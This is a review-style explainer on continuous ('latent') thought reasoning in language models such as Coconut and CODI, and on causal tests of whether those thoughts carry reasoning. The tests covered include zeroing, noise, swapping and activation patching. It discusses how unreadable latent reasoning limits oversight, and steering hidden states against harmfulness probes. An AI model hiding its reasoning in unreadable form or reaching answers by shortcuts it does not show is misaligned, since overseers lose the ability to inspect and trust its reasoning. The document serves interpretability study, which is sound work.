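# Causal Tests of Whether Continuous Thoughts Carry Reasoning

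## Continuous thoughts and how models learn to use them

A continuous thought is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model computes and then takes as its next input, where a written word would normally go. The model computes several of these vectors between the question and the answer without writing anything down. They are also called latent thoughts or latent tokens. Their main attraction is speed. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) measured 0.09 seconds per school arithmetic problem with continuous thoughts, against 0.26 seconds with written reasoning. But nobody can read the vectors like written reasoning, which has raised safety concerns, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) point out in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* This also makes it unclear whether the vectors contain any reasoning.

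### From hidden state to token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position, partly through attention, which lets a position draw on the vectors at all earlier positions. These vectors are called hidden states, and the one from the top layer is the last hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, the 124-million-parameter model used in most of the early experiments, the last hidden state consists of 768 numbers.

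To produce the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state $h_t$ at the final position by a matrix $W$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks a token, looks up its embedding, and feeds that embedding into the first layer to begin the next step. The first layer receives only the identity of the chosen token, not the last hidden state.

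Chain of thought uses this cycle by having the model write out reasoning steps before the answer. Each written intermediate result goes back into the stack as input, so the next step can start from it. Without written steps, the model has to get from question to answer within the layers it has.

### The Coconut loop

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input without converting it to a token. The question goes in as ordinary tokens, followed by a special token that marks the beginning of the thoughts. The last hidden state at this marker is the first continuous thought. The model takes it as the input for the next position, and the last hidden state there becomes the second thought. After a set number of thoughts, a second special token marks the end, and the model returns to generating ordinary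 tokens and gives its answer.

If the begin marker stands at position $i$ and the end marker at position $j$, the inputs up to a position $t$ between them are

$$E_t = [\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\,], \qquad i < t < j$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. The recurrence is in the second half of the list, where each hidden state reappears as the input one position later. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, shorten this to $h_k = f(h_{k-1})$. The short form is handy for proofs, but it drops the first half of the list. The question's tokens stay in place throughout, and every later position can attend to them.

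Hao and colleagues tried using a small classifier to determine when the model should stop generating continuous thoughts. A fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that instead, with six thoughts for arithmetic.

### A curriculum that takes the written steps away

The loop is easy to build, but how to train it is less clear. A model can learn written reasoning by imitating examples, but nobody knows what the right vector for a given step would be. Hao and colleagues borrowed a solution from Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024). In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng and colleagues started with a model that wrote out every step, then deleted the reasoning from the front a little at a time, training the model further after each deletion, until it went straight from question to answer. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy, while the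 same model, trained only on questions and answers, reached 29% on four-digit numbers. That work used no continuous thoughts, so a curriculum that gradually removes written steps can evidently move a good deal of computation into the ordinary layers by itself.

Coconut puts thoughts where Deng and colleagues left a gap. At stage $k$ of training, $k \times c$ continuous thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of thoughts per step. Take a problem from the arithmetic data. John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. What does he pay in a year? The written solution has four equations:

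- 4 − 2 = 2 (inches of growth)
- 2 / 0.5 = 4 (months between cuts)
- 12 / 4 = 3 (cuts a year)
- 100 × 3 = 300

In the initial stage, the model learns to write all four equations. In the first stage after that, with $c = 2$, two thoughts replace the first equation and the model writes the other three. By the third, six thoughts replace the first three equations, and the model writes only the last one before the answer. A final stage keeps the six thoughts and removes all remaining written reasoning, however long the solution is.

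The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts. The error signal passes back from that text into the vectors, so training shapes a thought by whether it helps predict what follows. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective does not push a thought to compress the step it replaced. The two thoughts that replace "4 − 2 = 2" may encode a 2, something else that is useful later, or nothing useful if the model can predict the remaining text some other way.

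### CODI and self-distillation

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that training in many stages was a weakness, since a model that forgets or only partly learns something at one stage carries the fault into the next. CODI trains in a single stage. It feeds hidden states back into the model much as Coconut does, but first passes each one through a small two-layer network. The same model is trained both as a teacher, which writes out the reasoning and the answer, and as a student, which runs through six continuous thoughts and then answers. The total loss is a weighted sum of three terms: the teacher's error in predicting the written reasoning and the answer, the student's error in predicting the answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ (for knowledge distillation), which measures how far the student's hidden state lies from the teacher's at one chosen position.

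Both runs pass through the prompt "The answer is:", and at its colon the model is about to produce the answer. In the teacher's run, that position has attended to all the written steps, so its hidden state should carry their effect. The distillation loss is the average absolute difference between the two runs' hidden states at the colon, taken over all $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

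The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that this term pulls the student towards the teacher without changing the teacher.

With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, close to the 44.1% of a model that writes out its reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed the matching term, accuracy fell to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model without any reasoning steps. They also had to leave the last equation out of the teacher's text. When they included it, the teacher could copy the final result to the colon without reasoning, and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%.

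Coconut's guidance for the thoughts comes from the remaining written steps, while CODI's comes from one position after the thoughts end. The training data does not specify the content of any single thought in either method. *SIM-CoT* (2025) classes Coconut's supervision as answer-level and CODI's as trajectory-level, and proposes supervising each step as the remedy. "Trajectory-level" seems to overstate a match at a single token. Shen and colleagues themselves note that CODI's error signal has to pass back through six or more positions before it reaches the first thought.

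### The three tasks

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. That is little data for teaching a new way of reasoning, so *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to generate about 400,000 more in the same format. The resulting dataset, GSM8K-Aug, has about 378,000 problems after cleaning, with solutions reduced to bare equations. The problem about John's grass is typical. Models are still tested on the original GSM8K test problems.

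*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced ProntoQA. A program generates a small hierarchy of categories and a true-or-false question about it. For example, an item might state that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous, and that Fae is a cat, then ask whether Fae is not herbivorous. The answer is true. The items in the Coconut experiments use invented words and longer chains. Saparov and He used hierarchies without branches and added distractor sentences so that a model could not guess the answer from surface cues.

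Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to get a task with more wrong turns. The categories in each problem form a branching graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 "is-a" links. In one problem, Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Those three statements are scattered among twenty others, and the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Only "lempus" can be reached from Tom by following the links. Questions in both logic tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing is right half the time.

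### The original results

The Coconut paper compares its method with pause tokens, which Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Think before you speak*. A pause token is a learned filler input that they append to the question several times before the answer begins. Each pause gives the model another column of hidden states to compute with, but it doesn't carry any result from the previous step back to the first layer, because the input vector is the same every time. Goyal and colleagues worried that a model might skip the tokens. They found clear gains on most tasks when pauses were present in both pretraining and finetuning, and much weaker gains when they added pauses only in finetuning.

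Hao and colleagues reported the following accuracies for GPT-2, in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Stepwise deletion (Deng and colleagues' method) | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
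| Coconut's curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's curriculum, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

These figures come from a small 2019 model and don't show what language models can do today. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got similar results when they retrained Coconut on GPT-2, with 33.1% on GSM8K and 98.0% on ProsQA. The gain was smaller on larger models. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B scored 42.2% without reasoning and only 43.6% with Coconut.

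The main result was on ProsQA, where Coconut beat written reasoning by almost twenty points. Hao and colleagues attributed this to continuous thoughts keeping several search paths open at once, but later work disputes that explanation. Their own results also give some reason for caution. The same curriculum scored 96.6% with pause tokens in place of the thoughts and 95.5% with nothing in their place, and the older deletion method scored slightly higher than Coconut. Most of the improvement on this task appears with the curriculum, even without continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues conceded that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks.

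On GSM8K, by contrast, continuous thoughts scored ten points higher than pause tokens under the same curriculum, and accuracy rose as the number of thoughts per step increased from zero to one to two. This is the best evidence in the original paper that feeding the hidden state back has an effect, although later experiments with more closely matched training have tested this more rigorously.

Without the curriculum, Coconut did no better than a model with no reasoning steps, and on ProntoQA it dropped to chance. Zou and colleagues offer a proof that the curriculum is necessary, because a model that starts with its own thoughts has no valid reasoning to build on. But CODI beats Coconut on GSM8K without such a curriculum, so the model probably just needs guidance from written steps in some form. CODI also performs about as well as written reasoning, which casts doubt on Zou and colleagues'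 claim that continuous thoughts must do worse at exact arithmetic because errors accumulate when the model doesn't correct them by choosing a token at each step.

### The direct route from question to answer

When the model writes its answer, it attends to all earlier positions, including both the question and the thoughts. Information from the question can therefore reach the answer either through the thoughts or directly.

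The training objectives leave both routes open. Zou and colleagues write Coconut's loss at stage $k$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta\!\left(S^{(k+1 \dots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

where $S^{(k+1 \dots M)}$ is the written reasoning still to come, $h_k$ the thought and $x$ the question. CODI's student loss likewise conditions the answer on the question and the thoughts together. Either loss goes down when the prediction improves, whichever route the improvement came by. If the question alone is enough, the thoughts can hold anything.

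A model can work out an answer by the direct route, without guessing or relying on a surface cue. The multiplication model of Deng and colleagues had only this route and got nine-digit products right. Models that do have thoughts can also use the direct route. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the thoughts short in trained Coconut and CODI models, the answers on ProntoQA and ProsQA almost always stayed the same, even with no thoughts left. On GSM8K-Aug, the models did need some of their thoughts.

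High accuracy with continuous thoughts therefore does not show whether the answers depend on what the thoughts contain. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) argues that the thoughts are placeholders and that the model uses shortcuts to get its answer from the question. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues copied internal states between runs of CODI and concluded that its thoughts hold intermediate results that the answer needs. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) is the main source for a third view, that how much a thought influences the answer varies with the thought, the task and the model.

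## The interventions and what each one measures

The three views differ on how changing a model's thoughts would affect its answer. Researchers therefore let a trained model run, alter one or more thoughts partway through, and compare the resulting answer with the one the model gave undisturbed. They took the idea from work on written reasoning, where the same doubt had come up earlier because a model can write out sensible steps and still get its answer some other way.

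### Earlier tests on written reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They let the model write its reasoning and then interfered with the text in four ways:

- cutting it off after each sentence and asking for the answer at once
- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there
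- replacing the whole text with rows of dots
- rewording the beginning and letting the model write the rest again

If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut short, the model had probably settled on it before it finished writing. If dots help as much as reasoning does, the benefit comes from the extra computation. If rewording lowers accuracy, the model may be storing information in its choice of words. Each test can only rule out one of these possibilities, and Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of them as proof that the written reasoning is the real reasoning. For the cuts, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the text was left, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means that cutting never changes the answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy school science questions 0.02, so the same model relied on its reasoning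 far more for some tasks than for others. The dots did not improve accuracy.

The mistake test comes closest to what researchers later wanted to do with continuous thoughts. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of everyone owns at least four. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model computed 6%, found no such option, and picked 4.67%. The model visibly used the wrong number in its next step, which is better evidence than a changed answer alone.

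Researchers can delete or blur a continuous thought, but they can't directly write a specific wrong value into it, because nobody knows how to construct a vector that means "20%". To insert a wrong value, they have to take it from a run in which the model produced that value itself.

### Setting a thought by hand

The theory of causation has a notation for this kind of change. As *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains it, $do(X = x)$ means that an experimenter fixes $X$ at the value $x$, whatever its usual causes would have made it, and leaves the rest of the system to work as before. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* applies this to continuous thoughts. For a question $x$ and thoughts $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the intervention $do(h_t \leftarrow \tilde{h}_t)$ overwrites thought $t$ with some other vector $\tilde{h}_t$. The model then computes every later thought, and finally the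 answer, from the altered sequence:

$$\tilde{h}_{t'} = f(\tilde{h}_{<t'}, x) \quad \text{for } t' > t, \qquad \tilde{y} = g(\tilde{h}_{1:T}, x)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$, which are the model itself, and the thoughts before $t$ stay the same. The thoughts after $t$ may change because the model now computes them from different inputs. Comparing $\tilde{y}$ with the original answer $y$ therefore captures the full effect of thought $t$, both direct and through later thoughts. To measure only the direct effect, a researcher can hold the later thoughts at their original values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this kind of restriction path patching.

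Dilgren and Wiegreffe took this example problem from the GSM8K-Aug test data. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend?

$$3 \times 10 = 30, \qquad 8 \times 5 = 40, \qquad 30 + 40 = 70$$

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this problem through a Coconut model built on GPT-2 and multiplied each thought by the token-scoring matrix $W$. The highest-scoring token was 30 for the second thought and 40 for the fifth. For the hidden state that the model computed from its last thought, it was 70. The numbers can therefore be decoded, but this doesn't establish that the model uses them. The interventions on Carmen's problem from here on are illustrations, not reported results. They show what each intervention should do to the answer if the second thought does hold the 30 and the fifth does hold the 40.

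### Deleting, averaging and adding noise

The simplest interventions overwrite one thought with something uninformative. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares six versions, where $\mu$ is the average of all thoughts, $\mu_t$ the average of the thoughts at step $t$, $\epsilon$ random noise and $\sigma$ its strength:

| Replacement for $h_t$ | Formula | What is left of the original thought |
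|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $0$ | Nothing |
| Overall average | $\mu$ | Features common to all thoughts |
| Step average | $\mu_t$ | Features common to thoughts at this step |
| Thought plus noise | $h_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | The whole thought, blurred |
| Overall average plus noise | $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ | Features common to all thoughts, blurred |
| Step average plus noise | $\mu_t + \sigma\epsilon$ | Features common to thoughts at this step, blurred |

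All six interventions leave the question and the earlier thoughts intact and keep the targeted thought's position in the sequence, so the model still has the same number of computation steps.

Zeroing needs no tuning and works the same way in every model. But besides Carmen's 30, it removes whatever all thoughts have in common, perhaps including a signal that the model is still reasoning and should not answer yet. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score text, labels zeroing off-distribution by construction, so a wrong answer may reflect damage rather than the missing number. Heimersheim and Nanda consider averages slightly more principled, since a hidden state of zero has no special meaning in the model. The step average seems the fairest of the six interventions for Carmen's problem because it removes the 30 but leaves a vector roughly like a typical second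 thought.

Adding noise to the thought itself is different because it leaves the 30 in place. Whether the model can still recover it depends on $\sigma$. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such results are highly sensitive to the noise level, and that a model can recover the right completion with only slightly weaker noise. An unchanged answer therefore means little unless the noise was strong enough to hide the content.

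Random noise pushes a thought in no particular direction. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* also uses a targeted push. Its authors train a probe, which is a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether, say, a request is harmful. They then look for the smallest shift that brings the probe's estimate $P$ below a threshold $P_0$:

$$\min_{\epsilon, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(h + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \|v\| = 1$$

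Here $v$ is the direction of the shift and $\epsilon$ is its size. The shift preserves most of the vector, and the experimenters know in advance which way the output should move. Their perturbation success rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o judged that the output moved that way. A low rate could mean that the thought has no influence, or only that the probe found a direction the model doesn't use.

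### Shuffling, stopping early and removing everything

Shuffling keeps all the thoughts but changes their order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) defines several kinds of shuffling for written reasoning, from scrambling single tokens to moving whole lines. Continuous thoughts can only be shuffled in the coarser way, because each vector moves as a unit. The experimenter has to let the model finish all its thoughts before rearranging them, because otherwise the model would compute new ones after each move.

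Shuffling the vectors proves little in Carmen's problem, because the order of 30 and 40 doesn't matter in a sum. A model that relies on both numbers could still answer 70 after a shuffle, and so could a model that ignores them. The test is more useful where order matters, as in subtraction, but even there each vector might carry enough information about its role for the model to use it correctly after a shuffle.

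Early stopping keeps the first $k$ thoughts unchanged and never computes the rest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do this by inserting the end-of-thought marker early. If they stopped Carmen's run after the second thought, the model would have the 30 but not the 40. It could still reach 70 by working out the sudoku part from the question. Stopping early also shortens the sequence, so unlike overwriting, it removes computation as well as content.

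Setting $k = 0$ removes all the thoughts, leaving only the direct route from question to answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its first test because it shows whether the model can do without the thoughts. Overwriting one thought at a time can't show this, because the other thoughts may compensate for the one overwritten.

### Swapping and patching

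A swap replaces a thought with one from the model's run on another problem, the donor. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the general form an interchange intervention, in which the model runs on a "base" input while some of its variables take the values they would have had on a "source" input. Because the inserted vector is a real thought, a swap usually disturbs the model less than replacing the thought with zeros does. The swap removes what was specific to the original problem but keeps whatever the two problems have in common.

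Suppose the donor problem has Carmen solving 6 crosswords and 4 sudokus at the same speeds, which gives 60 + 20 = 80. The experimenter takes the second thought from that run, which should hold 60, and puts it in place of the 30. The original question is still in the model's context, so the model should still compute 40 for the sudokus. If it uses the thought as an intermediate result, it will answer 60 + 40 = 100.

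Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing a donor input that differs from the original in few respects, so that the experimenter knows which difference caused the change. But the two inputs can be too similar. A donor with 6 crosswords and the original 8 sudokus has the answer 60 + 40 = 100, which is also the predicted result of the swap, so the experimenter couldn't tell whether the model had used the 60 or copied the donor's final answer. The donor's vector can also be too close to the original vector. According to *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), Coconut's thoughts on different problems converge to nearly identical points after two steps. Swapping two such vectors would leave the answer unchanged even if the model depended on them entirely, so the distance between them is worth checking first.

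The experimenter can also swap all the thoughts at once. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* exchanges thoughts at random between problems and lets the model continue from them. If all the thoughts for Carmen's problem came from the donor, a model that relied on them would answer 80, not 100.

Activation patching, as most researchers describe it, starts from the other end. It involves three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

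1. a clean run on the original problem, with the internal states saved
2. a corrupted run on an altered problem
3. a second run on the altered problem, with one saved clean state copied in

Patching copies a state from a clean run into a corrupted run and measures how far this restores the clean answer. The experimenter can copy a state at any single layer and position, so patching can be more precise than replacing a whole thought. To create the corrupted run, the experimenter can add noise to the question's embeddings or use a similar question with a different answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the similar question because they suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution. Aswal and colleagues take this approach with continuous thoughts, using a partner problem from the same dataset.

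If the donor problem is the corrupted run and the experimenter copies in Carmen's original second thought, the model has 30 for the crosswords and 20 for the sudokus. It should answer 50, which is neither the clean answer nor the corrupted one. If the experimenter also copies in the fifth thought, the model has 30 and 40 and should give the clean answer, 70. Aswal and colleagues therefore patch the thoughts together as well as one by one.

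### Counting changed answers

The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers before the intervention minus the share after it:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{before}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{after}}$$

The flip rate counts every answer that changes, right or wrong. For $N$ problems and an intervention at thought $t$, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* defines it as

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } \tilde{y} \ne y}{N}$$

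The answer inconsistency rate in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* is the same quantity under another name, measured after a swap.

An intervention can change many answers while barely changing accuracy. If an intervention on 100 problems turns 12 right answers wrong, turns 10 wrong answers right, and changes 8 wrong answers into other wrong answers, the flip rate is 30% but accuracy falls by only 2 points. The 10 corrected answers offset most of the 12 new errors, and the other 8 changes don't affect accuracy. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts have no influence unless the flip rate is also low.

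For early stopping, Dilgren and Wiegreffe record two numbers per problem. The first match is the smallest number of thoughts at which the model gives the same answer as with all six. The stable match is the smallest number at which adding more thoughts no longer changes the answer. If Carmen's run gave 40, 70, 30 and then 70 every time as the number of thoughts rose from zero to six, the first match would be at one thought and the stable match at three.

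*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* instead looks for the correct answer, which needn't be the model's usual one. It finds the first step $k_i$ at which problem $i$ comes out right and reports the share solved by step $k$:

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[k_i \le k]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Carmen's problem would count as solved from the first thought onwards, even though the answer after two thoughts was wrong. $S(k)$ can never fall, and on multiple-choice questions some of its rise will come from lucky guesses, so it shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a model that stops at step $k$.

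### Measuring shifts in probability

An intervention can make a model much less sure of its answer without changing it. To catch this, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. If the clean run puts almost all its probability on 70, the divergence is approximately $-\ln Q(70)$. A KL of 2.0 then means the other run gives 70 a probability of about 14%, and a KL of 0.5 means about 61%.

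Aswal and colleagues build their measure of patching, the indirect effect, from two such divergences. They measure how far the corrupted run lies from the clean run, and how far the patched run lies from it, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They skip fixed phrases such as "The answer is:", which would be the same in any run. If the KL is 2.0 for the corrupted run and 0.5 for the patched run, the indirect effect is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. If the patch made things worse by raising the KL to 3.0, the indirect effect would be −0.5.

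The 0.75 depends on the choice of measure. The same patch raised the probability of 70 from 14% to 61%, only a little over half the distance to certainty. Measured by final answers, it succeeded completely, because 70 is now the most likely answer. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of measure can change which parts of a model look important. They prefer the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer (here 70) minus its score for a particular rival (here 80).

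*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also uses KL to measure how changing one thought affects later steps. It overwrites thought $t$, stops the reasoning at a later thought $s$, and measures how much the probabilities for the correct answer's tokens shift. The average over all problems is the influence $W_{t,s}$. A large value means thought $t$ affects what the model could answer at step $s$, even if the final answer stays the same.

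### Necessity, sufficiency and content

A thought is necessary if removing it changes the answer or lowers accuracy. Any claim of necessity must specify the intervention, because a thought can be necessary when it is replaced with zeros but unnecessary when it is replaced with a step average. Early stopping and all the deletions test for necessity, but they can't identify what was lost. If Carmen's model answers 13 after a thought is zeroed, the model may have lost the 30, or the zeros may have disrupted it in some unrelated way.

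A thought is sufficient if it can carry an answer from one run to another. A necessary thought isn't always sufficient. In the patching example, the model needs the second thought in the original run, but patching in that thought alone gave 50 instead of restoring 70. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. When an answer needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't restore the answer. When either A or B is enough, restoring one works, but corrupting only one changes nothing. The second case matters for continuous thoughts because the question is always available as a second source of information. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses "sufficiency" differently, to mean the number of thoughts a model needs before the correct answer can be read out.

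Content-specific dependence is the most demanding of the three. The answer has to change in the way that the inserted content predicts, which is why the experimenter should write down the prediction before running the swap. For Carmen's problem with the donor's 60 in the second thought, the possible outcomes are:

| Answer | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| 100 | The model added the inserted 60 to its own 40 |
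| 80 | The inserted thought carried the donor's final answer |
| 70 | The thought is a placeholder, or the model recovered the 30 from elsewhere |
| An unrelated number | The swap damaged the computation |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same design for sums of three numbers. The base is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14, the source is 3 + 9 + 7 = 19, and a model that takes over the partial sum 3 + 9 = 12 from the source should answer 12 + 8 = 20. (The printed example has 11 and 19, because of a slip in the addition.)

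The matching measure is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls interchange intervention accuracy. If $y_i^{*}$ is the prediction for swap $i$, then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\tilde{y}_i = y_i^{*}\right]$$

A swap can change a model's output without producing the predicted answer. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports 384 swaps of intermediate states in a model that handles images and text. None produced the predicted answer and 24 matched the donor's final answer, but other measures showed that the swaps changed the output. Some of those 24 answers already matched before the swap, so a fair count would include only new matches.

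Controls help to separate the effect of changing a thought's content from the damage done by the patch itself. *Bypassing the Rationale*, which tests written reasoning, compares the harm from patching the reasoning with the harm from matched patches elsewhere. For Carmen's problem, a good control would be a thought from an unrelated problem that also holds 30, which would serve the same purpose as Lanham and colleagues' rewording. The answer should stay at 70 if the model uses the number, but change if foreign vectors simply disrupt the model.

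The task also limits what a swap can reveal. Arithmetic has many possible answers, so a model broken by the swap is unlikely to answer exactly 100. ProntoQA's questions are true-or-false, so a changed answer doesn't show whether the model followed the inserted content or was broken by the swap.

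## The view that the thoughts are placeholders

If a model's thoughts are placeholders, it should give the same answer whatever they contain. Yuyi Zhang, Boyu Tang and colleagues argue in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut behaves roughly like this. They find that interfering with a model's thoughts hardly changes its output, although the same interference with written reasoning often does. They also find that models trained on data with a built-in shortcut learn to use it. If both findings hold, Coconut gets its accuracy from cues in the questions, not from reasoning in its thoughts.

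Zhang and colleagues worked with four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3), each about sixty times the size of GPT-2 Small. For the interference experiments, they trained every model with Coconut on ProntoQA, the true-or-false logic task. Hao and colleagues' original curriculum lasted five epochs (full passes through the training data) per stage and fifty in all. Zhang and colleagues used one epoch per stage and six in all, reasoning that larger models start out more capable. The first epoch contains only written reasoning and each later one adds a thought, so the finished model has five thoughts. One epoch may be too little training for a model to learn to replace a written step with a thought.

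### Steering the thoughts and the written steps

The first experiment uses a targeted push, the smallest change to a hidden state that lowers a probe's estimate for some concept. Zhang and colleagues tested it on harmfulness and tone. For harmfulness, they took 520 requests from the AdvBench dataset, using 100 to train and test the probe and the other 420 to judge the model's responses. For tone, they asked the models for opinions on various topics, sometimes with an instruction to answer cheerfully, and tried to shift the output between cheerful and neutral. As a written counterpart to the five thoughts, they prompted the models to reason in at most five numbered steps.

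For Llama 3 8B, pushing written steps succeeded in 50% of cases and pushing thoughts succeeded in 5%, a contrast the placeholder view predicts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the rates were 11.87% and 9.62%. Qwen's written steps certainly have content, so a low success rate can't show on its own that a step is empty.

The comparison also changes more of the model's input for written steps than for continuous thoughts, even when the number of steps is the same. A written step is a sentence, so five steps of fifteen tokens each would give the experimenter 75 positions to push, compared with five for the thoughts. Pushing only five of the written tokens would be a fairer test.

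Harmfulness and cheerfulness aren't reasoning steps either. There is no obvious reason for a model trained to replace "every cat is a carnivore" with a vector to store a tone of voice there. It also doesn't need to, because the request itself shows whether it is harmful, and the instruction to be cheerful is still in the prompt. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) studies a Coconut model trained to detect harmful content. Harmful and harmless inputs already produce clearly different hidden states at the model's first latent step, and later steps separate them little further. This partly supports the placeholder view, since the later thoughts seem to add little. But it also suggests that the model detects harm as it reads the request, in which case altering the thoughts leaves the original source of the information unchanged.

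A further problem is the quality of the models' writing after training on ProntoQA. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is easy for a language model to predict and high when it is odd or garbled. On the opinion questions, they compared each Coconut model with the same model before the training:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity with Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2 | 238.2 |
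| Llama 2 7B | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 16.6 | 57.1 |

They take the higher values as a sign that the thoughts are poor representations. It seems at least as likely that training on ProntoQA's short, stilted sentences damaged the models' ability to chat. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the original models had neither the training nor the thoughts. Llama 3 8B, which shows the wide gap between 50% and 5%, also had the greatest deterioration in its text. GPT-4o, which judged whether the push had worked, would have had trouble spotting a change of tone in text that odd.

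### Swapping thoughts between exam questions

The swap experiment is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question. They shuffled the questions once and used that order in every run, so that each question always received its reasoning from the same donor. Llama 3 8B gave these results:

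| Reasoning | Accuracy before swap | Accuracy after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 62.8% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
| Coconut | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |

The model lost 19 points when given written reasoning from another question, but it did as well with thoughts from another question as with its own. Because a swapped thought is a real thought, this result is harder to dismiss than one from zeros or noise. It is also what one would expect if the thoughts held nothing useful about the question.

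The last column complicates the placeholder view, because 179 of Coconut's 1,000 answers changed while its number of right answers went from 609 to 610. As many as 89 right answers may have turned wrong and 90 wrong ones right, or fewer if some changes were from one wrong option to another. If the thoughts were strictly placeholders, with content that made no difference, no answers should have changed. Some of the changes may be noise, though, because the Coconut models' answers often didn't follow the required format and GPT-4o had to match them to the options. Running the same questions twice without a swap would show how many answers change anyway.

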